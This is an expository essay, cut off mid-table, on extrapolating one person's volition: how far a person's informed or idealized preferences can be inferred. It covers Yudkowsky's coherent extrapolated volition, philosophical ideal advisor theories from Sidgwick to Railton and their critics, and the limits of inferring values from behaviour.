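# Extrapolating one person's preferences: how far a person's values can be inferred from who they are now

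## What it means to extrapolate one person's volition

To extrapolate a person's volition is to work out what that person would want if they knew more, thought longer, or were more like the person they wish to be. Muehlhauser and Williamson's *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) traces the idea back at least to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a person's future good is what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to them. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the idea into artificial intelligence while asking what goal anyone could safely give to a machine far more capable than its makers.

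*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple example in which one of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him.

Fred's *stated preference*, what he says he wants, is box A, and so is his decision. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, which is what he wants once we discount his mistake about the boxes. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices suggest they want, given some assumption about how they choose, and in Fred's case the inference depends heavily on that assumption. An observer who sees Fred reach for A and assumes he knows what is inside will conclude that he would rather have an empty box than a diamond. If the observer assumes instead that he is guessing,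 they will conclude that he wants the diamond.

Yudkowsky lists several reasons why giving Fred box A is wrong. Fred would be happier opening box B. He will look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and picked A only because he guessed. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen B. These reasons all favor box B, so in this case it doesn't matter which one we use. In other cases they can conflict. For example, a drug might leave someone happy and free of regret, even though they would have refused it with full knowledge beforehand. Extrapolation builds on the fourth reason, which concerns what Fred would choose if something about him were different.

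Current work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, has its own names for these gaps. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, looks mainly at one person with one AI agent, and distinguishes an agent that follows the person's instructions from one that follows their intentions, their revealed preferences or their ideal preferences. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) describes the last kind of agent as doing what the person would want it to do if they were rational and informed. Volition roughly corresponds to these ideal preferences, though Yudkowsky also counts the person's wish to have a different character. Technical methods divide along the same line. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) puts inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from observed behaviour,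 under revealed preferences, and describes methods that try to remove cognitive biases as attempts at informed preferences. There is some pressure to move from revealed to informed preferences. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since a person's click on a link may neither benefit them nor reflect their values.

### Reconstruction and extrapolation

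Fred's case seems to need no explicit procedure. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we imagined an altered Fred and asked what he would choose. For harder questions, someone has to spell out that step because, as Yudkowsky remarks, we can't observe a person's volition directly. An extrapolator (the system, human or machine, that does the work) needs a procedure, which he calls a *dynamic*. The dynamic takes in knowledge about Fred, ideally a complete readout of his brain or at least an approximate model of his mind, and whatever else the extrapolator knows, such as where the diamond is. It produces an account of what Fred wants.

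The procedure has two parts, reconstruction and extrapolation. *Reconstruction* models the person's current beliefs, values and way of deciding. *Extrapolation* alters that model and works out what a person with those changes would want. If V is Fred's values, K his beliefs and D the way he decides from them, then his choice is D(V, K). Reconstruction estimates D, V and K from evidence. The simplest extrapolation replaces K with a more accurate K\* and computes D(V, K\*). For Fred, D(V, K) is box A and D(V, K\*) is box B.

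Yudkowsky later gave much the same recipe in a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's text, using their example of a person who mistakes a glass of bleach for water. A perfectly accurate model of that person predicts that they will drink the bleach, which is correct but useless as advice. The extrapolator has to separate the person's ultimate values from their factual beliefs, replace those beliefs with its own better ones, and run the model again. Yudkowsky also warned that an accurate model of human decisions would be highly messy, and that getting consistent wants out of it would take more than one neat operation. Separating V from K is therefore a convenience, and no one has shown that a brain can be divided that way.

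Either step can go wrong even if the other goes right. Suppose the extrapolator makes an error of reconstruction by watching Fred reach for A and concluding that he likes boxes on the left. Telling this model where the diamond is won't change its choice of box A, however careful the extrapolation. Now suppose the model correctly contains a man who wants a diamond and thinks it is in A, but the extrapolator supplies the missing knowledge by simulating forty years in the gem trade, at the end of which the simulated Fred is sick of diamonds and wants neither box. This alteration did more than correct a belief about two boxes, so the result doesn't answer the question about Fred. Yudkowsky's own, more extreme example of a failed extrapolation is a process labeled a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, which would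 fail even if it started with a perfect scan of Fred's brain.

### The three changes

Yudkowsky defines the alterations by imagining that the person "knew more, thought faster", and was more the person they wished they were. A further clause has people growing up together with others. When asked how anyone would do this extrapolation, he described upgrading a detailed model of one person's mind. His examples were adding new knowledge, having the person think for a year, and seeing what they believe after growing up for fifty years.

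The two boxes illustrate *knew more*. Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, gives a household example in its article *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you suppose your friend would ask for it if they knew there was no orange juice. The example changes only K, the friend's knowledge.

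*Thought faster* means improving the person's thinking without changing the facts they have. In the 2004 essay, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see, and prefer, a way of doing it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky uses the phrase to cover thinking better as well as longer. This person still wants the banana and only changes the plan, but thinking also includes hearing arguments about what to want. Arbital's example is a person bent on revenge against the Capulet family who would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. Thinking faster can therefore change V as well as D, so it matters which arguments the extrapolator allows. The Arbital article excludes any that would amount to hacking the person's brain, and proposes drawing the line between valid arguments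 and those that merely change minds in a way the person would endorse.

The condition *were more the person they wished to be* applies directly to a person's values. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. Unlike a friend, the extrapolator can look inside Fred's mind. It finds that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill. Fred also hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, and his wish to be rid of hatred would deepen over the years even after he learned that such beings are a myth. But the history of his mind shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that he came up with the reason about protecting others afterwards, as a rationalization. If the extrapolator reduces the hatred, the resulting Fred repudiates the killing and is horrified at his earlier self.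 Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

More knowledge about Steve might never have produced that result. The extrapolator may weaken the hatred and keep the moral belief because Fred himself sides with the belief. Yudkowsky makes this a general rule, so the procedure determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out his volition on anything else. The rule gives clear guidance when people know which of their conflicting motives they side with, but much less when they are torn about that too.

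Arbital's restatement replaces this third change with greater self-knowledge and "to some degree" greater self-control. Its example is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes and sincerely believes the motive is goodness of heart. If shown a printout of their own emotions, the campaigner would find a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. This is milder than the change to Fred, because the extrapolator shows the campaigner the feeling without reducing it. The difficulty remains, because self-control means that one part of a person controls another, and the article concedes that this raises the question of which part ought to.

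### Spread, muddle and distance

The further an extrapolation goes beyond simple cases like the diamond, the less likely it is to produce a single clear answer that Fred would recognise. Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of this difficulty, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

*Spread* is how far the possible results differ from each other. There is little spread if you will predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one, and more if you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one. That chance may come from quantum randomness, a settled fact the extrapolator doesn't know, or a calculation too large for it to finish. A better extrapolator could reduce the spread that comes from its own ignorance, but no extrapolator could reduce spread where the person's future opinion really is open.

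*Muddle* is self-contradiction within the extrapolated wants. For example, if you got a banana tomorrow you would not want it, but if you didn't get one you would complain that you wanted one. Others can still help someone whose wants are muddled. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could find out which they would take if offered all three at once, which they would most enjoy, or what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. One could also let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous, since they consistently want to avoid being poisoned.

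*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated want to the present person, with their actual decision as the zero point. At short distance, the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation, as Fred would about the diamond. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. Yudkowsky places Fred's volition about Steve at this distance. At long distance, the present person would find the result incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

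The same person can score well on these measures for one question and badly for another. Yudkowsky imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks what code for a benevolent AI follows from Fred's volition. Fred would need years of schooling before he could write any, versions of him whose histories diverged by chance would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise those versions of himself. Spread and distance are therefore both enormous. Yet even today's Fred, who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

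Extrapolating further does not always increase spread. Someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. If a person is unsure what kind of person to become, every decision that depends on this is uncertain too.

### Idealization and forecasting

Writers on the subject often use "idealize" and "extrapolate" interchangeably, but Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish them in a note. An idealized agent is a version of the person with certain perfections, such as logical omniscience (knowing everything that follows from what one knows) and infinite speed of thought. An extrapolated agent is what the person would be like after certain changes or experiences. It need not be ideal in any respect. For example, Fred with one added fact about a box is an extrapolated Fred, though he is still far from perfect. An extrapolated agent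 must also be reached from the original person by some process, which idealization does not require.

The restriction matters because anyone describing a perfect Fred can fill in their own notions of perfection. If I can specify that ideal Fred is wise, and I think wise people dislike diamonds, I can get any answer I like about the boxes. Yudkowsky insists on the path for a related reason. He writes that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", because the person's present judgement of wisdom is the only available standard for what counts as wiser. From there, we can work out what this person would call wisdom if they knew more, then what that slightly wiser self would call wisdom, while keeping track of the growing distance from the current self.

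A path alone is not sufficient either, because a forecast of what someone will come to want can include things that are no guide to their volition. In the discussion of Muehlhauser and Williamson's text, Yudkowsky gives the example of himself addicted to heroin. That future self would think heroin an absolutely great idea, but Yudkowsky does not want an extrapolator to treat this accurate prediction as a reason to give him heroin now. Happiness and freedom from regret, which were good guides in the case of the boxes, could both mislead here. Arbital makes the same point about whole civilizations, arguing that one cannot just ask an AI to predict what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI will itself affect what they think, and because without it they might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains.

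Still, extrapolation does involve forecasts. "Growing up for fifty years" is one, and the phrase doesn't rule out becoming addicted to heroin. Extrapolation differs from an ordinary forecast because the extrapolator chooses which changes to include. Learning a true fact, hearing a sound argument and understanding oneself better all count, but addiction does not. That choice requires a judgement about what improves a person, and Arbital acknowledges that even terms such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden. I doubt that any version of the idea can avoid such a judgement; at best, it can draw the judgement from the person whose volition is being extrapolated.

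### A definition or a method

Ideal advisor theories use extrapolated volition to define a person's good as what a fully informed, rational version of them would want for their actual self. Arbital's article goes further and uses extrapolation to define what "right" means when a given person uses the word at a given moment. Their mind at that moment fixes the meaning, so a pill that made them want to murder would not make murder right.

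The other use of extrapolation is to find out what people value. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, proposes building a system to discover what goals we would, on reflection, want machines to have, instead of programming a moral theory into them. Muehlhauser and Williamson take a similar view of extrapolating one individual's volition, which they call Personal CEV. It should help an AI learn with reasonable accuracy what is of value to that person, but it need not define what value is.

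An objection can therefore defeat one use without defeating the other. Suppose that for one person in ten thousand the informed self recommends something plainly bad for the actual self. The theory is then false as a definition of a person's good, because a definition has to hold in every case, but it could still be the best method available despite its errors. If no computer could ever run the extrapolation, the method would be useless, but the definition would be unaffected. Arbital grants that we can't run it, and concludes only that we must stay uncertain about what is right.

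Muehlhauser and Williamson also think that a definition must give an unambiguous answer in all cases, which may be asking too much. A good definition of a heap of sand, for example, ought to be vague, because the concept of a heap is vague.

The method still needs something definite to approximate. Yudkowsky, commenting on their text, compares a programmer who wants a chess machine and hears from a philosophy student that it should make good moves. The advice is true but useless to the programmer. A computable test for a won position would help, because the programmer could then define perfect play given unlimited computing power and look for feasible approximations. Someone extrapolating a person's volition is in the same position. If the person's possible extrapolations diverge and nothing settles which of them counts, the definition is incomplete and the method has nothing definite to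 approximate.

### The place of one person in coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky developed these ideas for a larger proposal, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), in which a very powerful AI would extrapolate the volition of all humanity and act where the results agree. He described the extrapolation as starting from a detailed model of each individual mind, and Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that extrapolating humanity's values might require at least partly working out how to extrapolate an individual's. The problem remains open, and *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) declines to rest its own proposal on CEV partly because that would require "solving the whole extrapolation problem". However, CEV depends less on extrapolating each individual than this suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that a crude model might be enough for the species, and that an AI might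 be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of extrapolated people would agree on something while remaining unable to say much about any one of them.

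## Defining a person's good by what an informed self would want

Philosophers who define a person's good by what they would want with better information usually start from a simpler view, that what is good for you is whatever you want. The problem is that people who lack information can want things that will do them no good, or fail to want things that would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives an example of each. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. Someone else would love pineapple but has no desire for it because they have never tasted it.

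Both cases leave room for *subjectivism* about well-being, the view that the right kind of desire for something makes it good for a person, rather than merely indicating that it is good. On a *full information account*, the right desires are those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts. Sobel traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who compared the value of two things for a person by asking which they would prefer if fully acquainted with both.

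### From Sidgwick to Railton

In a passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick identifies the good with the desirable. He uses "desirable" to mean what a person would desire, "with strength proportioned to the degree of desirability", if they judged that they could attain it by voluntary action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of attaining it. This need not be what anyone ought to desire. In the notation used for Fred and the two boxes, it is D(V, K\*), but Sidgwick's K\* contains more than true sentences. Fred only has to learn where the diamond is, while a person deciding whether to become a parent would also need to know how being one would feel.

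John Rawls (1971) applied the idea to whole plans of life. In the passage that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, a person's good is the plan they would choose "as the outcome of careful reflection", after using all the relevant facts to consider what it would be like to live out each available plan. Rawls adds deliberation to the foresight and desire that Sidgwick requires. Because the person compares plans, they may also drop a desire that fits badly with their others.

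Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed something closer to a psychological test. He imagined confronting a person's desires with the relevant facts, vividly and repeatedly, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Desires that would survive this process or arise from it were rational. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary of the debate, describes Brandt's theory as one that equates utility with the satisfaction of the desires of a person's fully informed self. The test is causal, since whether a desire counts depends on what the facts would do to it, not on how well the person could defend it. Even a craving picked up in childhood counts if it would survive repeated exposure to the facts.

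John Harsanyi (1982) defined a person's rational wants as the preferences they would have if they knew every relevant fact, "always reasoned with the greatest possible care", and were in the frame of mind that best favors a rational choice. His definition therefore changes how the person thinks as well as what they know, since a person can know every fact and still reason carelessly, or reason with care while exhausted or furious. But nobody can apply the condition about frame of mind without first deciding what makes a choice rational.

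Peter Railton (1986) asked what a person would "want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and without "cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Lapses of instrumental rationality are failures to take effective means to one's ends. The information now includes facts about the person, such as the bitterness that the campaigner against green shoes had overlooked. Railton also separated the informed self, who does the wanting, from the actual self, whose good is in question. Connie Rosati later called theories of this kind *ideal advisor theories*.

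### Why the informed self has to advise

Muehlhauser and Williamson explain the need for an advisor with the example of someone who wants to see a movie but doesn't know when it starts. Looking up the session times would be good for this person, but their fully informed self already knows the times and has no desire to look them up. If a person's good were whatever their informed self would want to do, looking up the times would have no value for this person, which is absurd.

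Giving someone the knowledge they lack also removes any needs that came from lacking it. A film-goer who already knows the showtimes, for example, doesn't need to look them up. Goods that depend on other limits disappear too. A person with a bad temper may do well to leave the room before an argument starts, but a perfectly rational version of them would stay calm and have no reason to leave. Railton's formula handles both cases because the informed self considers what the actual person should want in their real situation. That self would want the film-goer to look up the times and the hot-tempered person to leave.

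In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) considers four readings of Railton's formula and rejects three. He argues that an informed self can't want a person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. The informed self might know that the best showing of a film is at 7:40, but a film-goer who has never heard of that showing would have no reason to set out for it. We therefore have to specify how the person could rationally come to have the recommended desire. Shemmer concludes that the informed self can reasonably recommend only what its information would support if it were reliably conveyed to the person.

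Fred is in the same position. His informed self would want him to want box B, but Fred has guessed A and has no reason to switch until someone tells him otherwise. Shemmer's limit applies to an extrapolator that only gives advice, but not to one that hands Fred box B, since he then doesn't have to acquire a new desire first.

### The argument for correcting desires

The case for consulting an informed self has three premises:

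1. Many of a person's actual desires rest on error.
2. A desire that rests on error has no authority over what is good for that person.
3. Correcting the error gives authority to the desire that results.

If all three hold, a person's good is what they would want after someone had corrected all their errors.

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) opens with examples that make the first premise hard to deny. A thirsty man wants to drink the contents of a glass until he learns that it is poison. He wants to see another man hanged until he learns that the man is the defense attorney, not the accused. He considers leaving philosophy to become a lifeguard, but is less inclined to do so when he learns that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers.

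The second premise is plausible for means and more doubtful for ends. The thirsty man wants the glass only because he wants a drink, and his mistake about the glass is no reason to discount his wish for a drink. Sobel describes a proposal by the philosopher Donald Hubin that counts only *intrinsic* desires, those for things a person wants for their own sake, and only the ones the person actually has. On his view, if someone gets a thing and it disappoints them, that is a sign that they never intrinsically wanted it. Fred does want the diamond, so that desire explains why box B is good for him, without any appeal to a better-informed Fred. Idealization is needed only if ignorance can also corrupt ends, as it seems to when the woman wants the marriage for its own sake.

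On the third premise, Loeb says only that the later desire in each of his examples *seems* to be progress and that the information *seems* responsible for it. Information can change a desire without correcting anything. A patient with no false beliefs about the heart surgery she needs might consent to it, then refuse after watching a vivid film of surgeons opening a chest. The film adds true information, but the dispute is over whether that gives her refusal more authority than her earlier consent. The conclusion also goes beyond correcting one error, which we can often picture, and involves correcting all of them at once, which we can't.

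### Enoch's challenge

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions whether a subjectivist is entitled to correct desires at all. He compares correcting desires to looking after a watch. It makes sense to check that the battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading instead determined what time it was, whatever it showed would be right, and that reason for checking the battery would disappear.

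If desires track independent facts about what is good, it makes sense to correct them, just as it makes sense to repair a watch that tells the wrong time. Subjectivists can't give this reason, because they don't think desires track such facts. Enoch concludes that they have a natural rationale for relying on actual desires, but that doing so gets many cases wrong, such as a desire to enter a doomed marriage. Relying on corrected desires gets more cases right, but he argues that any good reason for correcting them assumes there was already something for desires to be right about.

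Enoch considers other defenses of appealing to corrected desires. A subjectivist might say that corrected desires simply match our judgements about cases better, but many possible theories could do that, and Enoch wants a further reason. David Lewis had pointed to ordinary practice, in which people unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully and trust the desire that results. Enoch answers that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that full imagination helps them detect values that exist independently of their desires. He makes an exception for someone who holds that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers a tidier replacement, which can include corrected desires. Sobel points out that many prominent defenders of informed desires, including Railton and Brandt, presented their theories in that spirit, so Enoch's conclusion is much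 narrower than his title suggests.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel also thinks Enoch overlooks the obvious reason for idealizing, which is to give the person an accurate idea of what they are choosing. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers cleanse the person's palate between flavors, make sure they are equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavor. None of these precautions assumes that some flavor is the right one to prefer, and the testers can work double-blind. The precautions do help the person learn an independent fact, but that fact is about what each flavor is like for them.

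By the same reasoning, a desire formed under a false picture of a thing is in a sense a desire for what the person falsely imagines, rather than for the thing itself. The woman wants a happy marriage to a man she has partly made up. Letting that desire determine her good would give authority to a desire that is not for the man as he actually is. Sobel adds that full information would be a poor choice for anyone trying to rig a theory to produce familiar answers, since critics regularly complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

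Enoch also argues that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because their guiding thought is that a person's good must engage that person as they are. Railton had warned against an account of someone's good that was "intolerably alienating". Sobel replies that people don't feel alienated from desires they would have if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and a parent can reasonably tell a child to try something because the child might like it. People do feel alienated from some of the desires they already have. Fred actually wants to kill Steve, but he would disown that desire if he saw where it came from.

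I find this reply convincing for corrections that improve a person's view of their options, such as learning where the diamond is or what pineapple tastes like, or thinking longer about where a plan would lead. But it doesn't cover every change that Yudkowsky's extrapolation would make. Weakening Fred's hatred doesn't give him a more accurate picture of Steve's death, so that change needs a different justification, which in Yudkowsky's example comes from Fred's own moral beliefs. Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind needs separate support for the same reason.

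### Whether one mind could hold the information

Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast of the options. Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he had argued that full information can't provide one, and called the whole approach "unworkable". He objected that a person has many informed selves, at different times, who may disagree. He also had two objections about how any single self could acquire the information.

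Muehlhauser and Williamson set out the two claims behind the objections: some lives can be evaluated only by living them, and living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's example in the 2009 paper is a first kiss. A self that lived through a person's possible lives in sequence, remembering each, could not learn again after its first kiss what it is like to kiss someone having never kissed anyone before. To avoid this problem, Sobel considers an informed self that forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end.

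His first objection to this *amnesia model* is that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike living it. Suppose the informed self suddenly remembers both a life of devout prayer and a life of gambling. It would see both from an outlook that neither the believer nor the gambler had, and it may be unable to appreciate what either valued. His second objection is that the process might drive the informed self insane. We could stipulate that the self stays sane, but perhaps any self similar enough to the original person to speak for them would go mad, leaving no suitable advisor.

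One reply is that evaluating a life doesn't require living it. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa argued in his 2006 doctoral thesis that a judge could assess a life accurately from propositional knowledge, the kind that sentences can express, without taking the point of view of the person living it. In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's text, Yudkowsky similarly suggests that the extrapolator give the extrapolated volition an abstract model of possible lives to look over, so that it never has to live them or forget them. He admits that he doesn't know how the volition could then have values about conscious experiences without having any such experiences itself.

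Gwern instead gives up the assumption that the ideal judge never errs. He argues that the assumption would defeat every ethical theory, because by Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting problem, no algorithm can decide every interesting question about what arbitrary programs do. If we treat lives as programs, no judge could rank all of them correctly on any theory. This is a good answer for an extrapolator, which only has to do better than the person's untutored guess, not rank every conceivable life. It works much less well for a subjectivist definition, because if an advisor can be mistaken, there must be something for it to be mistaken about, and Enoch's comparison with an ordinary watch applies again.

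The definition might survive if it required less information. Gwern quotes Mark Murphy's suggestion that a theory with a more modest requirement could escape the objections from Sobel and Rosati, and Sobel notes that such requirements already existed. Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that their imagination be accurate. Fred would pass Williams's test after learning one fact. But someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no false beliefs about it, so the test leaves out one of the cases that made informed desires attractive. Lewis's requirement covers pineapple, but it runs into Sobel's problem again for lives very different from one's own.

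### Rosati on perspective and authority

Connie Rosati makes a related argument about perspective in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). People evaluate things from a point of view made up of their traits, memories and concerns, which would have developed differently in different lives. To know what each possible life would be like for the person living it, an informed self would have to occupy all these points of view, and Rosati doubts that any one person could combine them. In a 1997 thesis replying to her, Beaulieu argues, according to Gwern, that a good enough memory would let one self appreciate many viewpoints. But Sobel's amnesia objection arose from the difference between remembering a life and living it, so memory alone doesn't resolve the problem.

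Rosati also asks why anyone should listen to such an advisor. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her article, she argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about. According to Beaulieu, this connection fails because a full information account identifies a person with their current motivations and only adds facts. People also ask what kind of person to be, and may hold ideals that conflict with those motivations. For example, a timid man may admire courage. If the advisor reasons from his present fears with better information, it may recommend a safer job, and he can fairly object that this advice suits the man he hopes to stop being.

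Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among their motivations, so the advisor has to take them into account. This answer works for the timid man, and for Fred, who already hopes to be rid of his hatred. It helps less with someone who has no settled ideal and wants to know which one to adopt.

A year later Rosati proposed two-tier internalism. As Sobel describes it, a person's good depends on what they would want under idealized conditions, but only if the actual person finds those conditions authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Yudkowsky similarly writes that our volition should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Sobel says he would resist Rosati's proposal, though he thinks it does more than Enoch's insistence on actual desires to protect people from an alien conception of their good.

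### Better off dead

Sobel's 1994 paper also raises the worry that an informed self might judge the actual person better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that an advisor could be right to recommend death, since death can sometimes be better for a person, but Sobel thinks that an advisor used to a far superior existence would judge unfairly. People imagining their own lives after severe brain damage may be too struck by the decline to see what such a life would still contain, and the informed self may see ordinary human life the same way.

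Yudkowsky replied that this looks like an effect from prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses relative to their current situation. A loss typically hurts about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. Experimenters can use this to lead people into circular preferences, so he argues that an extrapolator seeking consistent wants must restate gains and losses as evaluations of outcomes anyway. It should then give the extrapolated volition an accurate model of the original person. The volition would no longer see the person's present life as a terrible drop from its own, and would correctly predict that the person would experience improvements as large gains.

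Suppose the advisor's existence is worth 100, the person's life 10 and death 0, and the advisor counts losses double. Compared with its own existence, the person's life is a loss of 90, which the advisor feels as −180. If it still counts death as 0, death looks better. Restated as outcomes, the life is worth 10 and death 0, so the person should live. The error arises because the advisor compares the life, but not death, with its own existence. Loss aversion alone doesn't produce it. If the advisor compared death with its own existence too, death would feel like −200 and the life would still be better.

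Yudkowsky's reply removes that error but assumes that the person's life is worth 10. Sobel can still ask whether a self that has known something far better would value ordinary life above zero. The accurate model of the person helps the advisor understand how that person experiences their own days, but someone still has to decide how much those experiences are worth. Loss aversion may not always be a mistake, either. Someone who would refuse a slightly better house to keep the one they grew up in may simply value what they have. If their preferences are circular, something has to change, but that doesn't show they should give up this attachment.

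Another commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's text thought the advisor would recommend raising the person to the advisor's own level rather than recommending suicide. That advice is sensible if someone can carry it out. But Railton's advisor considers the person's present situation, and most people have no such improvement available to them.

### The debate since 2015

None of these objections has ended the debate, and Sobel didn't treat his own as final. In 2009 he called informed desire accounts the most plausible available, but acknowledged that serious criticisms, including those in his 1994 paper, still needed an answer. His 2016 book, *From Valuing to Value*, defends subjectivism.

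More recently, philosophers have disagreed about whether subjectivists need to idealize and what purpose idealization would serve. Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have missed the different roles idealization can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism fundamentally requires idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists have supposed. Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) defends the opposite view.

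A subjectivist who doesn't idealize can still be selective about which actual desires count. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2017) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioral sense, as when a person is disposed to go after it, from wanting it in a fuller sense, and argues that the fuller sense is the one relevant to well-being. Someone might go to a dull meeting without being at all attracted to it, and getting there then does little for them. The pineapple example is also less of a problem for such views than it appears. A person who tries pineapple will like it, and a subjectivist can count that liking as an actual attitude in the life where they eat it, without asking what an idealized self would want.

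This dispute affects how much an extrapolator has to do. If Dorsey is right, it can't infer a person's good from their current desires, even with a perfect record of them. If Lin is right, much of its work is to reconstruct which of the person's actual desires are for ends and which are only for means, and a record of their behavior may not show this.

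## Inferring values from a person's present mind and behaviour

Yudkowsky's recipe is to correct the beliefs in a model of a person and run the model again. Suppose Fred mistakes a glass of bleach for water. He values a drink of water at 10, a mouthful of bleach at −1,000 and staying thirsty at 0, and he does whatever has the highest expected value. He is 99.9 per cent sure that the glass holds water, so the expected value of drinking is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 9, and he drinks. In the earlier notation, this decision is D(V, K). The extrapolator has the correct information about the glass, so it changes the 99.9 per cent to zero. Drinking now has an expected value of −1,000, and the modelled Fred leaves the glass alone. If the corrected beliefs also include a tap across the room, and he values the walk at −1, he goes to the tap for a total of 9.

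Fred's values are the same in both runs. He disliked bleach all along, but this had little effect on his first decision because he thought bleach was so unlikely. It is therefore reasonable to call the second decision his own.

A much simpler model, with the single rule "when thirsty, drink any clear liquid in a glass" and no figures for water or bleach, can predict that Fred will drink. But this model contains no beliefs for the extrapolator to correct. So even accurate prediction, which Yudkowsky thought straightforward given unlimited computing power, would leave the harder task of inferring a person's beliefs and values.

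### Where the recipe can break

Correcting a belief sometimes also changes a value. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* describes a man, Bob, who may be wrong about the moral status of fetuses. If he falsely believes that a fetus is aware of the outside world, correcting him may change what he wants done without changing his ultimate values. But he may also have formed his idea of what a person is while confused about consciousness. Once that confusion is cleared up, he will state different general rules about which things matter for their own sake. An extrapolator that corrected Bob's beliefs but held his values fixed would keep a rule that Bob himself would drop.

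Some wants are hard to state without the beliefs they rest on. A widow wants to be buried beside her husband so that they will wake together. If the extrapolator is sure that nobody wakes, it has to decide what remains of her wish. She might still want to lie near him, or to keep a promise, or she might stop caring where she is buried. She has never had to separate these, so her present mind may not contain the answer. One could reply that the extrapolator needs only a good procedure for changing beliefs in a detailed model, and that the procedure can draw the line between belief and value for her, but someone has to choose that procedure, and the choice will affect where she is buried.

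True beliefs also don't repair a faulty way of deciding. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. If this smoker already knows everything about tobacco, K\* is the same as K and the corrected model still smokes. To help, the extrapolator has to attribute the smoking to a fault in D and the wish to quit to V. Another observer might hold that the smoker values cigarettes and talks about quitting because people expect it.

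### One choice, three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle disputes of this kind. It uses three objects to describe a person. A *policy* π is the complete rule for what the person does in every situation. A *reward function* R scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and bias, so it covers D and must also include the effects of false beliefs. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

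The proof assumes that the observer knows Fred's policy perfectly, so watching him for longer would add nothing. The policy includes his answers to questions, since talking is also behaviour.

Suppose Fred has a glass of water and a glass of bleach, both clearly labelled, and takes the water. At least three explanations fit his choice.

| Explanation | Score for water | Score for bleach | How Fred chooses | What would help him |
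|---|---|---|---|---|
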